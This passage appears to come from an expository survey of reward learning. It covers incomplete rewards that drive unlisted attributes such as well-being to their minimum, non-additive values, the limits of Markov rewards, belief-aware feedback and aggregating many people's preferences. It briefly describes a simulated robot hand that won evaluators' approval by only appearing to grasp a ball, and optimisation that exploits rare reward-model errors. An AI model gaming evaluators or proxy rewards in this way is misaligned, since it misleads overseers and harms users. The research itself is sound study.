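- Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, having more of one attribute means having less of another.
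- The robot's reward rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.
- The robot keeps changing the world until its reward approaches the highest feasible value.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the robot's reward omits ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward includes.

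A robot that optimizes an incomplete reward eventually pushes the human's true utility down to any given level or below, however low that level is, if two conditions hold. First, moving far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad for the human. More precisely, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u must form a closed and bounded set. Second, an attribute that the reward ignores must be able to fall far enough. Without the first condition, such harm is not guaranteed for every incomplete reward.

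Suppose a video service affects watch time x and well-being y, both measured as changes from their present levels. True utility is x + y, and the resource limit is eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2, so the present state, x = y = 0, is the best possible. The table shows what happens as a system rewarded only for watch time increases x.

| Watch time | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
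| 0.5 | −1.05 | −0.55 |
| 0.69 | −5.07 | −4.38 |
| 0.693 | −8.13 | −7.44 |

Watch time cannot exceed about 0.6931, but well-being falls without limit as watch time approaches that value. A small amount of optimisation does little harm, and almost all the damage comes from the last hundredth of a unit. True utility is a weighted sum in this example, so the harm comes entirely from omitting well-being. If the resource limit were x + y ≤ 0 instead, each unit of watch time would reduce well-being by one unit, and a system that wasted no resources would do no harm.

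A learner that only imitates has no incentive to make these trades. If it reproduces how often the teacher is in each state, it also reproduces the teacher's total for every attribute, including the ones nobody listed. If it matches only the teacher's watch time, well-being could still fall unnoticed. The teaching-risk bound limits that loss in a finite decision problem, but here well-being has no lower limit, so the diameter in the bound is infinite. The only safeguard is that the learner gains nothing by reducing well-being.

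Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The robot could hold every unlisted attribute at its present level, so any gain in reward would be a real gain, but it would first have to know what those attributes are. Or the human could keep updating the reward to cover the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough between updates. If the robot might waste resources, the only choice with a worst-case guarantee is to switch it off immediately.

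### Factors that do not add up

Even with a complete list of features, a weighted sum may be the wrong way to combine them. Shelly Kagan made this argument about ethics in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988). Philosophers often test whether a moral factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. If killing seems no worse than letting die in one such pair, some conclude that the distinction has no moral importance. Kagan objected that this inference assumes each factor contributes separately and by the same amount in every case. A factor could instead multiply the effect of another, or matter only when another is present.

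Pushing an innocent person into a pit seems much worse than failing to warn them about it. But if the person is trying to kill you, pushing them may be no worse than failing to warn them. A linear reward model with a single weight on pushing cannot fit both judgements.

A defender of the additive model can reply that the factor was badly described, and that the weight belongs on pushing someone who poses no threat. This amounts to including products of features in the model. The model can then fit any finite set of judgements, but a weight learned in one context no longer carries over to others.

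Another possible reply is that logarithms turn multiplication into addition, but this works only for choices between guaranteed outcomes, not for choices between policies, whose results usually depend on chance. Suppose two factors can each be 1 or 4, and the value of an outcome is their product. The sum of their logarithms ranks the outcomes in the same order. But a coin toss between (4, 4) and (1, 1) has an average value of 8.5, while one between (4, 1) and (1, 4) has an average value of 4, and the average sum of logarithms is the same for both.

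Some features also matter only because of their effects on other features. De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that human values have a generative structure that simple utility functions hide. He starts from the problem that people never get to demonstrate most of their values. For example, he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had to run away from one. Other people can still predict that he wouldn't want one there, because they know he values his health and that scorpions threaten it.

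On his account, the value of an outcome is its value for its own sake plus the value it adds by changing the chances of other valued outcomes. Suppose a vaccine cuts Miriam's risk of flu from 20 to 8 per cent, and having flu would be 10 units worse for her than not having it. Being vaccinated is worth 0.12 × 10 = 1.2 to her, purely as a means. If a learner trained on her getting the vaccine gives vaccination a positive weight, it would keep vaccinating her after the flu had died out. Giving the weight to avoiding flu instead would prevent this and could also let the learner predict her interest in other precautions.

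This objection concerns the choice of features rather than addition, since the formula is itself a sum. In reinforcement learning, the reward of a state is already distinct from the value of what follows, and de Font-Reaulx suggests building on that distinction. Means are hard to tell from ends, however, because potential shaping can move reward from one to the other without changing any behaviour in the original environment. He proposes using prior knowledge of people's beliefs and values to tell them apart, but he doesn't test this.

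Even a slight confusion of means with ends can produce a poor policy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that passes through an instrumental state on the way to a goal worth a large reward M. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the learned reward gives the instrumental state only M/20, staying there earns M/20 per step. If a full cycle takes 1,000 steps, continuing to the goal earns roughly M/1,000 per step, so the agent stays in the instrumental state and never reaches the goal.

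### Aims that rewards on states cannot express

The rewards considered so far depend only on the current state, or on the state and action, but some aims depend on more. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever it chooses. If the state records only the robot's position, no reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

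Suppose there are two states and two actions, and the robot should take each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this. If both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so taking the same action everywhere is also optimal. No reward can make only these two policies optimal, because the reward scores each choice separately and the aim depends on the combination.

Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of these sets had no suitable reward. The researchers also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

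Adding memory to the state can solve the problem. If the state includes the direction of the robot's first move, the reward can penalise any later change of direction. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a construction of this kind that resolves one of the counterexamples. With this memory, feature expectations work as before, but someone has to know what the state should record. The state space also grows, since remembering one of four directions roughly quadruples the number of states.

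Skalse and Abate (2024) study conflicting objectives in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They ask when a single reward can rank all policies in the same order as an objective that combines several rewards. They consider the whole ranking because a learner in a complex environment seldom finds the exact optimum, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

Suppose a car has two passengers and should do as well as possible for whichever is worse off. One policy gives them totals of (10, 0), another gives (0, 10), and tossing a coin to choose between the policies gives expected totals of (5, 5). The coin toss is best for this aim. But under any weighted sum of the two passengers' totals, the coin toss scores the average of the other two policies' scores, so it can't score higher than both.

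Skalse and Abate prove that if any single reward reproduces the ranking, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. The idea is that an aim based only on the k totals treats two policies as equal when all their totals are equal. A single reward with the same ranking therefore can't change in any direction that leaves all k totals unchanged. A policy's total reward is linear in its occupancy measure, so it has to be a weighted sum of the k totals, apart from a constant. This rules out several natural aims, except in trivial cases:

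- protecting the worst-off person;
- putting safety first and using comfort only to break ties;
- reaching a minimum level of safety and then maximising comfort.

Feature matching works better for such aims than reward inference does. If a teacher achieves (5, 5) and the learner matches each total to within ε, the worse-off passenger loses at most ε. More generally, the learner does nearly as well as the teacher on any aim that changes gradually with the feature totals, even if no single reward could express it.

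This doesn't extend to aims that depend on how results vary from trip to trip. Many people would rather have 5 units for certain than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has a higher average. Taking the square root of the total would express this caution, but a reward has to score each step separately. Without discounting, earning 4 units in one step and earning 1 unit in each of four steps both total 4, so the square root of the total is 2 in both cases. Taking the square root at each step and adding the results gives 2 in the first case and 4 in the second.

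Skalse and Abate show that rewards on states and actions generally can't express this kind of risk aversion. These rewards also usually can't express aims about what an agent could do, such as always being able to return to where it started.

### Concepts and beliefs

A person's choices also depend on the concepts they use to understand a situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a pedestrian standing in a bike lane without realising what it is. An observer who overlooks the pedestrian's misunderstanding might conclude that the pedestrian wants to be hit by a bicycle.

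In another of their examples, Alice wants coffee and strongly prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only by going through a building, which is unlocked, and into a courtyard. She thinks the building is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. A standard learner infers that she prefers the restaurant. Rane and colleagues instead jointly infer her reward and her construal, the simplified picture of the environment that she used to plan.

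They bound the performance gap from ignoring the construal by

γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · d,

where R_max is the largest absolute reward and d is the largest difference, over states and actions, between the real transition probabilities and the ones the person had in mind. The difference adds up over possible next states, so mistaking an open passage for a wall gives d = 2. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the bound is then 180, although no two policies can differ by more than 20. It is therefore uninformative about mistakes like Alice's.

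Simulations in three gridworlds provide more direct evidence. A demonstrator who didn't notice the passages reached the preferred goal only once. The standard learner inferred the wrong goal with high confidence, while the joint model inferred the right one. When 100 people judged the same routes, their inferences were closer to the joint model's than to the standard learner's. But the simulations covered only one known kind of misunderstanding, and a real observer wouldn't know in advance which concepts a person might lack.

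Mistaken beliefs also affect people who evaluate behaviour instead of demonstrating it. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, evaluators sometimes approved videos in which the hand seemed to grasp a ball but was only in front of it. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose interpreting such feedback as a judgment of what the person believed had happened.

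Let λ(ξ) be the true features of a trajectory ξ, b(o) the features a person believes it has after making observation o, and r the person's weights. The trajectory's true value is ⟨λ(ξ), r⟩, but the person's feedback is ⟨b(o), r⟩. If the learner knows b, each piece of feedback gives one linear equation in r.

Suppose the features are "ball grasped" and "hand near ball". If the person always believes that the two go together, b(o) is (1, 1) every time, and a score of 1 implies only that the weights add up to 1. A trajectory with features (0, 1), in which the hand is near the ball without grasping it, could then have any value. A score for one clear view of an open hand next to the ball would determine that value. Lang and Forré show that the ambiguity disappears if every feature vector possible in the environment is a linear combination of the believed feature vectors across all observations.

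A learner cannot realistically know b exactly or list everything a person thinks about. Lang and Forré therefore let the learner use a larger set of features, provided that a linear translation turns them into the person's features and agrees with the person's beliefs. They suggest that the internal representations of large AI models might provide such a set, but their work is theoretical and they did not test this.

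### One reward for many people

Developers usually train reward models for language models on comparisons from many people. For each pair of answers, a person picks the better one, and the developers fit a single reward that makes these choices likely. They usually use the same formula that T-REX applies to ranked demonstrations, in which a larger difference in reward makes a person more likely to pick the answer with the higher reward.

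In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) test this procedure against two standards from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets a higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some linear reward agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, the fitted reward gives the same ranking. A linear reward fitted in the usual way can violate both standards, even if each person's preferences follow a linear reward and everyone compares every pair.

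Suppose answers vary in detail and warmth. Two-thirds of people give detail a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 4. The rest care only about brevity, so they give detail a weight of −1 and warmth a weight of 0. Answers A, B and C have detail and warmth values of (3, 2), (2, 2) and (1, 1). Answer D has slightly less detail than C, and its warmth is higher by half that difference. Everyone therefore prefers D to C.

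If D is close enough to C, the fitted weights are about (0.36, 0.17). Taking away one unit of detail and adding half a unit of warmth lowers the reward by about 0.27, so D scores lower than C. The comparison between C and D has almost no influence on the fit because the two answers are so similar. The disputed comparisons with A and B mostly determine the weights because they involve much larger differences.

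The problem affects every common convex loss function, and counting only majority preferences doesn't solve it. Ge and colleagues instead build a ranking one position at a time. For each position, they consider only the answers that a linear reward can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and choose the one that wins the most head-to-head contests. This method satisfies both standards.

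More flexible rewards don't necessarily help. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and some small neural networks, can still rank responses against a unanimous preference. They treat written principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters, so a response could be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher reward. Choosing the comparisons differently may work better, because they show that linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality when the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point evenly in every direction, though majority consistency can still fail.

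In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) measure how far a linear reward is from meeting the standards. They give each response its own correction and look for the smallest total correction that respects every unanimous preference and, when the majority preferences are consistent, every one of those too. New responses have no corrections, so only the linear part is usable in practice. For this reason, a second version of the method also penalises the linear part's own violations. On one dataset of real preferences, this version produced 16 per cent fewer violations than the usual fit.

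These methods improve the compromise, but people with opposite preferences still get the same reward. If 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent another, a single reward disappoints nearly half of them every time. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, keep the weighted sum but give each person h their own weights:

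r_h(x, y) = ⟨φ(x, y), w_h⟩,

where x is the prompt and y the response. A neural network learns the features φ from many people's comparisons. For a new person, the features stay fixed and the system learns only w_h, which is an ordinary statistical fitting problem.

The theory implies that with a fixed number of people, the error bound levels off above zero, however many comparisons each person makes. As the number of people grows, the bound falls to zero in proportion to one over the square root of that number. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each comparison comes from a separately chosen person.

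To test the method, Barreto and colleagues simulated people who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. The system wasn't given these properties. From ten comparisons by a new simulated person, it predicted that person's other choices about 70 per cent of the time. Two large language models given the same ten comparisons in their prompts did no better than chance. The simulated people had linear preferences by construction, which favours the method. The method also matched or beat the others in most tests where reward models trained on real preferences stood in for people.

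Personal weights alone don't settle a decision that affects everyone, such as how cars should behave at a crossing. If each person's reward is linear in the same features, any weighted sum of their rewards is also linear in those features, and its weights are the same weighted sum of the personal weights. Skalse and Abate showed that a single reward can't combine people's rewards in any other way, so it can't guarantee priority to whoever is worst off. Someone also still has to decide how much each person counts in the sum.

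### Linear layers over learned features

Reward models for language models usually end in a linear layer. A neural network turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, and the last layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results. Ge and colleagues note that the reward is therefore linear once the rest of the network is fixed. Brown and colleagues make the same point to show that their assumption of a linear reward is less restrictive than it looks.

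For such a model, R(π) = ⟨w, μ(π)⟩ holds exactly, where μ(π) is the average of the network's features over the responses that policy π produces. If we treat choosing a whole response as a single decision, then γ = 0 and the loss bound for imperfect features becomes ε + 2ε_R. A language model that matches a good teacher's average features therefore does nearly as well as the teacher, provided the true reward is close to a weighted sum of the network's features whose weight vector has length at most 1.

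The bound requires ε_R to be at least as large as the error on every possible response, but training only reduces the average error on responses that people compared. Optimisation may lead to rare responses with much larger errors, as with the learned reward that was wrong only on the hard shoulder. Neu and Szepesvári's objection about units also applies, because the scale of a network's features is arbitrary.

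Learned features are also harder to inspect than hand-written ones. An engineer can read the weight on the 500th feature, but that weight has no obvious meaning if nobody knows what the feature measures. Brown and colleagues' test is also limited by the choice of features, because it requires the human's own reward to be at least approximately linear in them.

Barreto and colleagues took a reward model trained without distinguishing between people and refitted only its last layer for each new simulated person. This didn't improve its predictions. They conclude that the model's features didn't capture the differences between people, in which case no choice of last-layer weights could recover them. Ten comparisons per person may also have been too few to fit that layer, but features trained to distinguish people did much better with the same ten.
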